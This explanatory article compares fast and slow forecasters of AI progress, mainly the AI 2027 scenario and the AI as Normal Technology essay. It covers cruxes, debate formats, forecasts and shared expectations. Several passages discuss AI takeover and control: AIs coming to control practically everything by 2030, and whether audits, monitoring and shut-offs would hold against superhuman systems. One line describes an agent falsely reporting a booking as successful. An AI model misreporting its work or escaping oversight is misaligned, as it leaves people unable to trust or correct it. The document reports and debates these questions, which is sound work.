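# Structured debates and forecasting exercises between fast and slow AI forecasters

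## Who the fast and slow forecasters are, and how they have been brought together

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will transform research and the economy. Fast forecasters see a substantial chance that this will happen within about a decade, usually because they expect AI systems to take over the work of improving AI. Slow forecasters expect the effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did. Since 2022, research institutes and magazine editors have brought members of both groups together to work on the same questions in forecasting tournaments, joint studies, workshops and written debates. The organisers wanted to learn exactly where the two groups disagree, and what evidence from the next few years would favour one view over the other.

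Two documents published in April 2025 show how far apart the fast and slow forecasters are. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company whose AI systems write code better than any human by March 2027 and outdo people at every task by the end of that year. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, claims that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter of the same name that Kokotajlo's group often asks them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look pretty much like 2025, and the group then presses them about 2035 or 2045.

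Both sides were looking at the same AI systems. Helen Toner (2025) illustrated this with one chart in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a talk given the month after the two documents came out. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate, and found that it doubled about every seven months. If that trend continues, AI will do month-long tasks by 2030. Others object that an employer has little use for a worker who succeeds half the time, that the tasks lack any of the context of a real job, and that they cover only software and reasoning. Toner thought there was some truth in both readings.

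In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do what people can do), and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. He also said that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but gives people specific hypotheses to argue with.

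### The vocabulary

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. The two sides can have different cruxes. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, thinks the ability of AI systems to improve their own design is central, and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor hardly mention it. They replied in AI as Normal Technology that it is not a crux for them, because the obstacles that matter lie outside the system and better technical design cannot remove them.

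Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work of improving AI, up to the point where no human is needed. A modest early example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system built around the company's language models. It found better algorithms and, according to Toner, sped up the training of a Gemini model by about 1%. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into actual use by firms, laboratories and governments. Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example in the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which have the same title as the essay.

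A superforecaster is a generalist forecaster with a top-ranked record on questions that have already resolved. Not all superforecasters are on the slow side. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* ranks Lifland first on the forecasting platform run by RAND, the American policy institute.

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event on the assumption that another has happened, such as the chance of explosive economic growth if AI research becomes fully automated by 2030. The device is useful because it separates two ways of disagreeing. Write A for explosive growth and B for automated research. Then

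P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B).

In an invented example, Ann gives B a 10% chance, and gives A a 40% chance if B happens and 2% if it does not. Her overall forecast for A is 5.8%. Ben shares both of her conditional forecasts but gives B a 60% chance, so his overall forecast is 24.8%. Carl agrees with Ben about B but thinks it would barely affect A (4% with B, 2% without), so his overall forecast is 3.2%. Ann's and Carl's overall forecasts are close, but if B happens, Ann's rises to 40% and Carl's only to 4%. B is therefore a crux for Ann but not for Carl, and an organiser who asked only for P(A) would miss this.

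### Three kinds of crux

The questions that have come up in these exercises fall mostly under three headings: autonomy, experiments and institutions.

The question about autonomy is whether AI can do research unsupervised, which means choosing a problem, pursuing it for weeks, noticing its own mistakes and changing course. In 2025, according to Toner, researchers still had to check nearly everything their coding tools produced, and it was unclear whether the tools would acquire "research taste", the judgement about which experiment is worth running. She treated the question of whether future AI will remain a tool at all as a separate debate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can and should keep AI a tool. Toner pointed to the strong commercial incentives to build systems that take a high-level goal and pursue it with little review.

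The question about experiments is whether trials, data and computing power limit the pace even when machines do all the thinking. A drug candidate still has to be tested in patients, and a new training method still has to be run on chips. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same doubt about building AI itself in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote with members of the *AI 2027* group. They do not believe that AI matching top humans can be built inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from a feedback loop with the real world, and that loop runs at its own speed.

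The question about institutions is whether firms, regulators and users set the pace, however good the technology is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages by which AI moves from the laboratory into society: someone develops a capability (the large language model), someone turns it into a product (an AI code editor), individuals learn to use it, and organisations and laws change around it. They regard the last stage as the hardest to predict. AI as Normal Technology gives the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the consequences of the delay.

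These headings partly overlap. For example, deploying a system in a real company is both an experiment for the developer and a step in diffusion for the company. The distinction still matters for interpreting the exercises, since someone who concedes every point about autonomy can remain a slow forecaster because of the other two headings.

### Four formats

In a tournament, many people put probabilities on the same list of questions, and the organisers score the forecasts as the events do or do not occur. This makes the forecasts easy to compare and, for questions about the near future, gives a record of who was right. It doesn't reveal much about why people differ unless the organisers also collect written reasons, and nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people will necessarily be able to tell, even afterwards, whether someone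 has built AGI. If they are right, a question about its arrival may never resolve cleanly.

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree and who decide in advance what to examine and what would count as evidence. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced the idea to a dispute with his wife, Anne Treisman, about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and he would get that result. Within minutes she would find a way to explain it within her theory. He did the same when she tested his view.

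The first project Kahneman called an "adversarial collaboration" was about regret. He held that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do, while Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec had found that old people dwell more on what they left undone. Kahneman suggested that this late regret was wistful and mild. They ran the experiment together and found that it is mostly wistful but can be intense, so everyone was partly wrong. (Kahneman later learned that Latham and Locke had done something similar in 1988.) A later collaboration with Ralph Hertwig, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, was less friendly but led to a written protocol. Participants accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results, and the arbiter keeps the records.

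Kahneman valued the method because each side pushes for the tests most awkward for the other, which exposes weaknesses that a theorist working alone would avoid testing without noticing. He did not expect it to change many minds. Gary Klein, in *Conversations With Kahneman*, recalled about six years of work with him on expert intuition, which ended in a 2009 paper subtitled "A Failure to Disagree". They agreed on when people should trust an expert's intuition, but kept their opposite attitudes to it. Forecasters of AI are in a worse position than these psychologists because they cannot run an experiment on the 2040s. They have to rely on discussion, conditional forecasts and questions that resolve soon.

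A workshop brings a small group together in person for a day or two, so participants can correct misunderstandings at once. Narayanan and Kapoor took part in eight to ten moderated conversations in the year before September 2025. They preferred these to written rebuttals partly because the conversations were private and edited before publication, which left people free to ask stupid questions. The drawbacks of workshops are that the group is small and hand-picked, and that outsiders usually have to rely on the participants' accounts of what happened.

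A published exchange (a debate in print, a critique and reply, or a jointly written essay) leaves a text that anyone can check. People also talk past each other most easily in this format, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about Alexander's long response to their essay. Kahneman thought most critiques useless because the critic attacks the opponent's weakest argument. He once persuaded two former friends to replace a hostile comment and reply with a joint piece, in which they opened with what they agreed on and then gave their conflicting views topic by topic. In a joint text, though, the authors look for wording that all of them can sign, and they may mean different things by it.

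### Two earlier debates

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky were already debating how fast AI would advance on a blog in 2008. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes their positions. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries and no single moment counts as the start. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superhuman in anything from a few hours to a few years, through more computing power and the new systems' own contributions. Hanson also expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading.

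By 2021 the safety researcher Paul Christiano had taken over the gradualist side. He predicted that world output would complete a doubling over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing roughly 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100%. Christiano expected gradual acceleration because a slightly worse version of any useful invention usually comes first and is already useful.

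Yudkowsky answered that some abilities have thresholds. He argued that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for science or technology, whereas companies select strongly for usefulness and will not pass up an enormous improvement that is easy to make.

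They then turned to self-improvement. Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky did not dispute the order but asked whether the interval might be five days rather than five years. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a small change can have a very large effect. If each neutron releases on average 0.999 new ones, a chain that starts with one neutron produces about a thousand in total and dies out, but at 1.001 the expected number grows without limit. Alexander did not find the analogy persuasive, because improvements to an AI do not decay as neutrons do, and because people can already do parts of a research job without being able to do all of it. The second point is still a reason to doubt a sudden jump, but it leaves open how quickly AI would improve.

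In the exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that regulators would delay imperfect AI products, but thought AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives society time to adjust, whereas Yudkowsky thought it would hide AI's progress until it was too late.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that they should look for testable predictions about the next five years, but had great trouble finding any, because steady growth looks the same as steady growth followed by sudden catastrophe until the catastrophe happens. Three months later they settled on a bet about whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Alexander admitted that he had not worked out how the bet related to the larger dispute. In an informal survey of readers, the median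 view moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), but the respondents had chosen to follow the debate, so the result is weak evidence about anyone else.

### Speed and worry

Christiano was not a slow forecaster in the sense used in this dispute, since he gave the fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance and his gradual version still ends with the world economy doubling in a year. Alexander quotes a commenter who found the gradual path potentially more frightening than the fast one, because the strategic situation would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans.

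Whether forecasters are fast or slow is a separate question from whether they are worried. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are fast and worried. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whom Toner cites as a sceptic of AI risk, expects future systems to stay under control because people set their objectives. *AI 2027* quotes a fast and hopeful passage from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which he looks ahead to superintelligence and a "glorious future". Narayanan and Kapoor are slow, but in the Asterisk essay they signed the statement that nobody has yet solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend.

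The division between fast and slow forecasters overlaps a good deal with the division between people who are more and less worried about AI, since someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years has an obvious reason to fear it. But recruiting people by how worried they are does not guarantee that they will differ on speed, and the gap between two groups' estimates of extinction risk does not measure how differently they expect science or the economy to develop.

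### The exercises since 2022

- 2022: In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts forecast the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes, from AI among other causes.
- 2023: In an adversarial collaboration, people worried about AI and people who were not looked for the sources of their disagreement over extinction risk.
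- 2023: The economist Matt Clancy and the researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated in writing whether AI will bring explosive economic growth.
- 2025: The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan published a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk* under the title "Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?"
- 2025: METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about a possible acceleration of research on AI itself.
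- July 2025: Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* group, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to look for strongly held near-term disagreements.
- September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their position that included a reply to Alexander's critique.
- November 2025: Carlini, Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published their joint essay on common ground.

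## The two positions in their holders' own terms

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen presented their case as a narrative scenario, with the reasoning in notes and supplements. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an essay that sets out a worldview and, by their own account, leaves most counterarguments for later. The two texts came out within two weeks of each other, so neither is a reply to the other. Members of the two groups then debated at least three times. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, also published a written reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes six of the essay's claims. Narayanan and Kapoor answered parts of this reply in their September 2025 guide.

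### The fast case

The fast case begins with coding. Lifland recalled on AXRP that around early 2024 Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train them for those. Coding suits such training because a computer can check much of the result. In the process that *AI 2027* describes, a company lets a model think for longer, or runs many copies and keeps the best answers. This takes a lot of computing power but yields better work than the model normally produces. The company then trains a new model to produce work of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the new model. The program AlphaGo became better than any human at Go in this way.

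AI 2027 forecasts when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and cheaper. It extends METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can handle, which had doubled every four months since 2024, rather than every seven as before. If the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. The forecast then allows for the differences between METR's tasks and real work.

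Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of inference. They think automatically graded coding problems leave out much of what software engineers do, and that AI's effect on real engineering looked modest in early 2025. The *AI 2027* team later agreed in *Asterisk* that test scores overstate practical usefulness, but they think the gap is smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

The second step is from coding to faster AI research. On the Lawfare podcast, Lifland hypothesized that a superhuman coder would raise research productivity "by a significant amount". *AI 2027* quantifies this with an AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain, the fictional company in the story, makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take, so it is lower than the speed-up in coding alone.

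The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of turning computing power into performance. The authors attribute about half of current AI progress to algorithms and half to additional computing power, which in the story keeps growing at its normal rate. A multiplier of m therefore speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of (m + 1)/2, which is 5.5 when m is 10 (the authors say about 5) and 25.5 when m is 50.

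| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | Stage of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solves well-specified coding problems fast, but does badly at long tasks |
| By January 2027 | Latest Agent-1 | 2 | An improved version of the same system |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | AI does all the coding |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Most human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
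| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 planned | 25 | AIs dominate the research |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human |

If each value held until the next one, the first nine months of 2027 would contain a little over nine years of algorithmic progress at the human pace. The authors don't expect such a rate to last. In their example, a training cost that normally halves every year would halve every 3.65 days with a multiplier of 100, but perhaps only five to ten times in total before the researchers ran out of improvements to find.

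The multiplier for March 2027 is surprisingly low. OpenBrain then has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast. AI 2027 attributes this to diminishing returns to coding and to bottlenecks elsewhere. For example, if coding took three quarters of the time on a project, making it instantaneous would finish the project four times as fast, and additional coders would make no difference. The higher multipliers later in the year therefore depend on AI taking over the rest of the research.

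The rest of AI research consists of running experiments and choosing which ones to run. In January 2027, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. AI 2027 acknowledges that taste is harder to train than coding, because there is less data and feedback takes longer. In the scenario, the automated coders build new training environments in which thousands of copies work together on research problems and get higher scores for more impressive results. By then the models are also good at grading work that has no single right answer. This is probably the weakest part of the argument, since a model can be excellent at writing code that a computer checks and still be a poor judge of which research results matter.

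Human researchers become dispensable gradually. In June 2027 OpenBrain's research would still slow by 50% if the company removed them. By September they can barely follow what the AIs are doing. Even then, the 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, speed up algorithmic progress only about fiftyfold, because they lack the computing power to run all the experiments they could.

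AI 2027 describes a scenario with four milestones. The superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and the superhuman AI researcher, which does every part of AI research better than people, arrives in August. An AI vastly better than the best human researcher follows in November, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. AI 2027 forecasts each interval by estimating how long people would need on their own and then shortening that estimate to allow for AI's help. For example, a step that would take people four years would take six months at an average multiplier of eight. AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so the development it describes for 2027 might take under three months or as long as five years.

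Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research output means proportionally more progress. They note that the number of papers on AI doubles in less than two years, while the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of a decade. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans, whose analysis of more than a billion citations found that new ideas have a harder time in fields that publish more. The AI Futures Project replied that this could happen in AI research as in anything else, but that the best estimates of algorithmic progress show the field moving very quickly. Neither point settles whether AI systems doing research would flock to popular ideas as human researchers do.

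In the last step, AI moves out of the laboratory. In July 2027 OpenBrain sells a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is better than the typical OpenBrain employee and can do many kinds of remote work. Lifland told AXRP that robots build more robots from 2028, and that by 2030, in the ending where the US-China race continues, the AIs control practically everything. People may still have to approve decisions, he said, but a country that insisted on making them itself would fall behind one that did not.

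The usual objection to fast forecasts is that firms and institutions take decades to adopt a new technology. The AI Futures Project answers that only three adopters matter much for its scenario: the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. It argues that AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and could use superintelligence, once they had it, to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group concedes that factories are a harder case. It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis. They did so because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment.

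### Dates and revisions

The *AI 2027* forecasters have given dates for several events, and comparing dates for different events makes their views seem to have changed when they haven't. The joint essay published by Asterisk defines strong AGI as AI that learns, adapts, works autonomously and coordinates at least as well as top humans. An automated coder, a much earlier milestone, is an AI that can take over an AI company's coding. The table gives the forecasters' medians.

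| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Strong AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | – | 2030 | – |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |

Between April and November 2025, the three authors pushed their forecasts for strong AGI back by two to four years. They attributed the change to events since publication and to improvements in their model. Notes they added to *AI 2027* record some of the corrections. In July 2025 they pushed the model's median for the superhuman coder back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced a graph because they had generated its curve incorrectly.

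Lifland's forecasts show why the milestones need to stay separate. His 2035 date from November 2025 was for strong AGI, while his mid-2030 date from April 2026 was for an automated coder, so the difference doesn't show that he brought his forecast forward by nearly five years. His date for the superhuman coder, a similar though not identical milestone, was already 2030 when *AI 2027* came out. In the August 2026 interview with AXRP, even Lifland wasn't sure whether Kokotajlo's original median of 2027 had been for AGI or for superintelligence.

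When the story came out, its timeline was faster than its authors' median forecasts. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten at the launch that readers might think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. So if 2027 ends without a superhuman coder, the story will have been wrong about the year, but the authors' forecasts will still be unresolved.

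Narayanan and Kapoor have not published comparable dates. Their essay describes what they regard as the median outcome but gives no probabilities, and the AI Futures Project complained that it could not get them to commit to any. The group instead guessed that they expect 50 to 100 years to pass before anything more radical than normal technology, based on the essay's comparison with people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could not have foreseen electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to a date in the joint essay in Asterisk, where they expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The fast authors have revised their dates by much less than that.

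### The normal-technology case

The normal-technology case builds on the stages, described earlier, by which AI moves from the laboratory into society. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor group these stages into methods, applications and adoption. They argue that each moves at its own speed, and that AI changes society only through adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in methods as a ladder, where each higher rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do a new task. Machine learning, for example, replaced hand-written rules with collections of examples. One might expect the top rung to be a system that does everything without further development, which would end the distinction between methods and applications. They agree that this has roughly happened with translation and games, but don't see it where mistakes have serious consequences or where a product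 has many parts. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but still need on the order of a million lines of other code around them.

Adoption then takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity did little to raise productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings, reorganise the work and train people differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following a similar course. They compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most rely on statistical techniques that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, since it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will fail.

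The AI Futures Project thinks that "AI as Normal Technology" focuses on the most cautious users, and that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it installs a prediction tool, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It thinks a general system that resembles a human assistant spreads more easily than any earlier technology because people can consult it as they would a colleague.

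In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that having access to a tool, or using it occasionally, is very different from reorganising work around it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 76% and 12% figures are so far apart that the two surveys must have counted different things or asked very different doctors. Both sides are describing the present, so better surveys could settle much of this disagreement.

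In a footnote, the AI Futures Project mentions a study that found AI made programmers less productive. The group writes that if a tool that lowers productivity spreads this fast, a useful one will spread even faster. But the study also fits the normal-technology view, in which people adopt a tool long before they learn to get much out of it.

### Capability and reliability

A system can be capable of a task without being reliable at it. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten has the capability, but few people would let it buy tickets unsupervised. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap and regard it as a major obstacle to useful AI agents.

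One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software. It seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests the model was partly relying on diagnoses that had already been made.

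Narayanan and Kapoor similarly doubt the exams and benchmarks used to track AI progress. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and the work that would change the profession most if AI could do it, such as preparing a legal filing, has no answer key. They conclude that the easier a task is to measure, the less likely it is to resemble professional work. They prefer studies in which professionals use a product in realistic conditions. As of April 2025, these studies generally showed modest gains, with AI assisting people more often than replacing them.

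In reply, the AI Futures Project points to what companies have released. In July 2025 the social network X put out an update of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The group also cites press reports that the White House may have used a chatbot to work out its tariffs of April 2025, which the government denied. The Grok episode is good evidence that some companies don't wait for reliability when mistakes do them little harm, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals, where a mistake can lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

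In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor announced plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which coordinates tests of AI agents, into an early-warning system for detecting when agents become able to transform a given field. In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, discussed Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. Such a demonstration may show that agents can do the work, but not that anyone could rely on the result.

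### Power and intelligence

Many arguments for superintelligence rely on a single scale of intelligence that runs from mice through chimpanzees and humans to future AI far above the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this scale. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little from their distant ancestors in biology, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think AI should be compared with people who are using AI.

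Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess, where a computer wins by calculating faster than anyone can and a human partner can hardly do better than defer to it. In most tasks, they expect people to be close to the best performance that chance allows. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

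The AI Futures Project objects to both parts of the argument. It compares the doubts about measuring intelligence to a mock paper that claims to prove no machine can be larger than a human, because size could mean height, weight or volume. A jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, and the group argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be just as clear a case. The group also sees no reason why human performance should be the limit. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but Philip Tetlock then identified superforecasters who beat them, and later methods of combining forecasts did better still.

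Narayanan and Kapoor replied in AI as Normal Technology that this supports their view. They say people became better forecasters through training, data and tools, with no change in their biology, and AI will be another tool for them. They claim that forecasting needs relatively simple computation, so a machine gains little from being faster, but they never meant that the best achievable accuracy is fixed forever.

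This answer addresses the history of forecasting but leaves open whether people will keep contributing anything when they work with AI. In chess, they stopped contributing. The scenario suggests the same would happen in AI research, where OpenBrain's people can barely follow the work by September 2027. A company could test this by comparing AI alone with AI and people together on the same research problems.

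The argument about power also underlies Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about safety. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably grow indefinitely, but think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They would use audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and narrow access rights, most of which engineers already use elsewhere. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, and the market to favour companies that do it well. Among developers of self-driving cars, for example, Waymo took safety seriously and came out ahead, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence.

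The AI Futures Project thinks such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level but inadequate afterwards. It compares them to a good password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. An agency defending itself against another also has to make sure that its own staff are loyal, and the group thinks the equivalent for AI is making sure that the systems want what people want. The group assumes that AI will far surpass people who have AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor deny this, so the two sides will keep disagreeing about safety until they settle that point.

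Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project answered that people said something similar about COVID-19 in early 2020, and that those who waited for proof of a pandemic lost time to prepare. This objection concerns what governments should do under uncertainty, and someone who expects AI to advance slowly could accept it.

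### Limits from outside the laboratory

The deepest disagreement is about whether a more intelligent system could remove the obstacles to its own use. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list outside obstacles that include regulation of medical devices and other risky products, privacy rules, and the large amount of unwritten knowledge in organisations. They add that the social burden of experiments on people limits how fast AI can learn anything new about medicine or economic policy.

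They also expect the economy to adapt. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. So a system that could do every job that exists today might not be able to do every job that exists when it arrives. This argument depends on people learning new work faster than AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in Asterisk that strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as people at switching tasks, so the argument could not hold once such a system existed.

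The AI Futures Project disputes that external limits on AI progress must be tight. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, some with 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades. The group attributes the difference to AI systems learning less than humans from each example, and sees no reason why that should remain true.

The two sides come closest to direct disagreement on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and that they expect its role to grow gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment. Its curves are continuous but very steep, and it compares them to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the next but nobody would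 want to ski down. Observing a gradual start would therefore not favour either position.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that even successful self-improvement would not change much quickly. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying its arrival would not "be an exception to these patterns", meaning the usual slow patterns of diffusion. In AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor say the AI community is nowhere close to self-improvement, and that they have since found many more unsolved research problems in the way than they had realised.

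Narayanan and Kapoor qualify this in a footnote to the same guide, where they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). This is consistent with their main answer, since they can think their view would probably still hold after RSI and yet be less confident in it. But it makes self-improvement a crux for them to some degree, even though they say it is not one. They haven't said how much their confidence would fall, which they could do with a conditional forecast of the kind described earlier.

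## What the two sides agree on

In July 2025 Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days at the CSET workshop looking for near-term predictions on which fast and slow forecasters strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. They disagreed sharply about the long run but had similar expectations for the next few years. Carlini then drafted a joint text, based on conversations at the workshop, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published on 12 November, lists eleven points of agreement, five about how AI will develop and six about policy.

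### Expectations for the next few years

Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They describe strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", AI that does virtually everything people do just as well, only faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect AI to be mostly a tool. People who lose a task to it will probably be able to switch to another, and industries will hand over work slowly, as they become convinced that the systems are reliable. They also expect AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically, because when AI takes over one part of the process, another becomes the bottleneck.

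This is a bigger concession from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen than it may appear, because in *AI 2027* algorithmic progress is already ten times the human pace in June 2027, two months before any AI can do every part of AI research better than people. They qualify the concession in a footnote to the joint essay, where they say they think AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it takes a long time to get from matching top humans at many jobs to matching them at nearly all. This exception covers the period in which their scenario differs most from the normal-technology view.

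All the authors also expect AI to "saturate" most existing benchmarks soon, matching or beating human experts on every task in them. They think that by 2027 or 2028 a single system, without special tuning for each test, could do this on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They think it could happen even with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games designed to show what AI still lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think this would make the work that benchmarks are meant to represent easy to automate. The *AI 2027* group takes some benchmarks more seriously, particularly those that test AI research.

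An AI can get high scores and still fail at ordinary errands. None of the authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on a normal website. Their main reason is that rare and unusual errors are hard to eliminate. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient flight but won't book one to the wrong city, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the website, book nothing and report that it had succeeded. The *AI 2027* group thinks developers will fix such errors plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Nobody can check the prediction yet. OpenAI advertises its GPT-6 Astra as the best model in the world at using a computer, but that claim only compares it with other models and doesn't measure how often a booking will go wrong.

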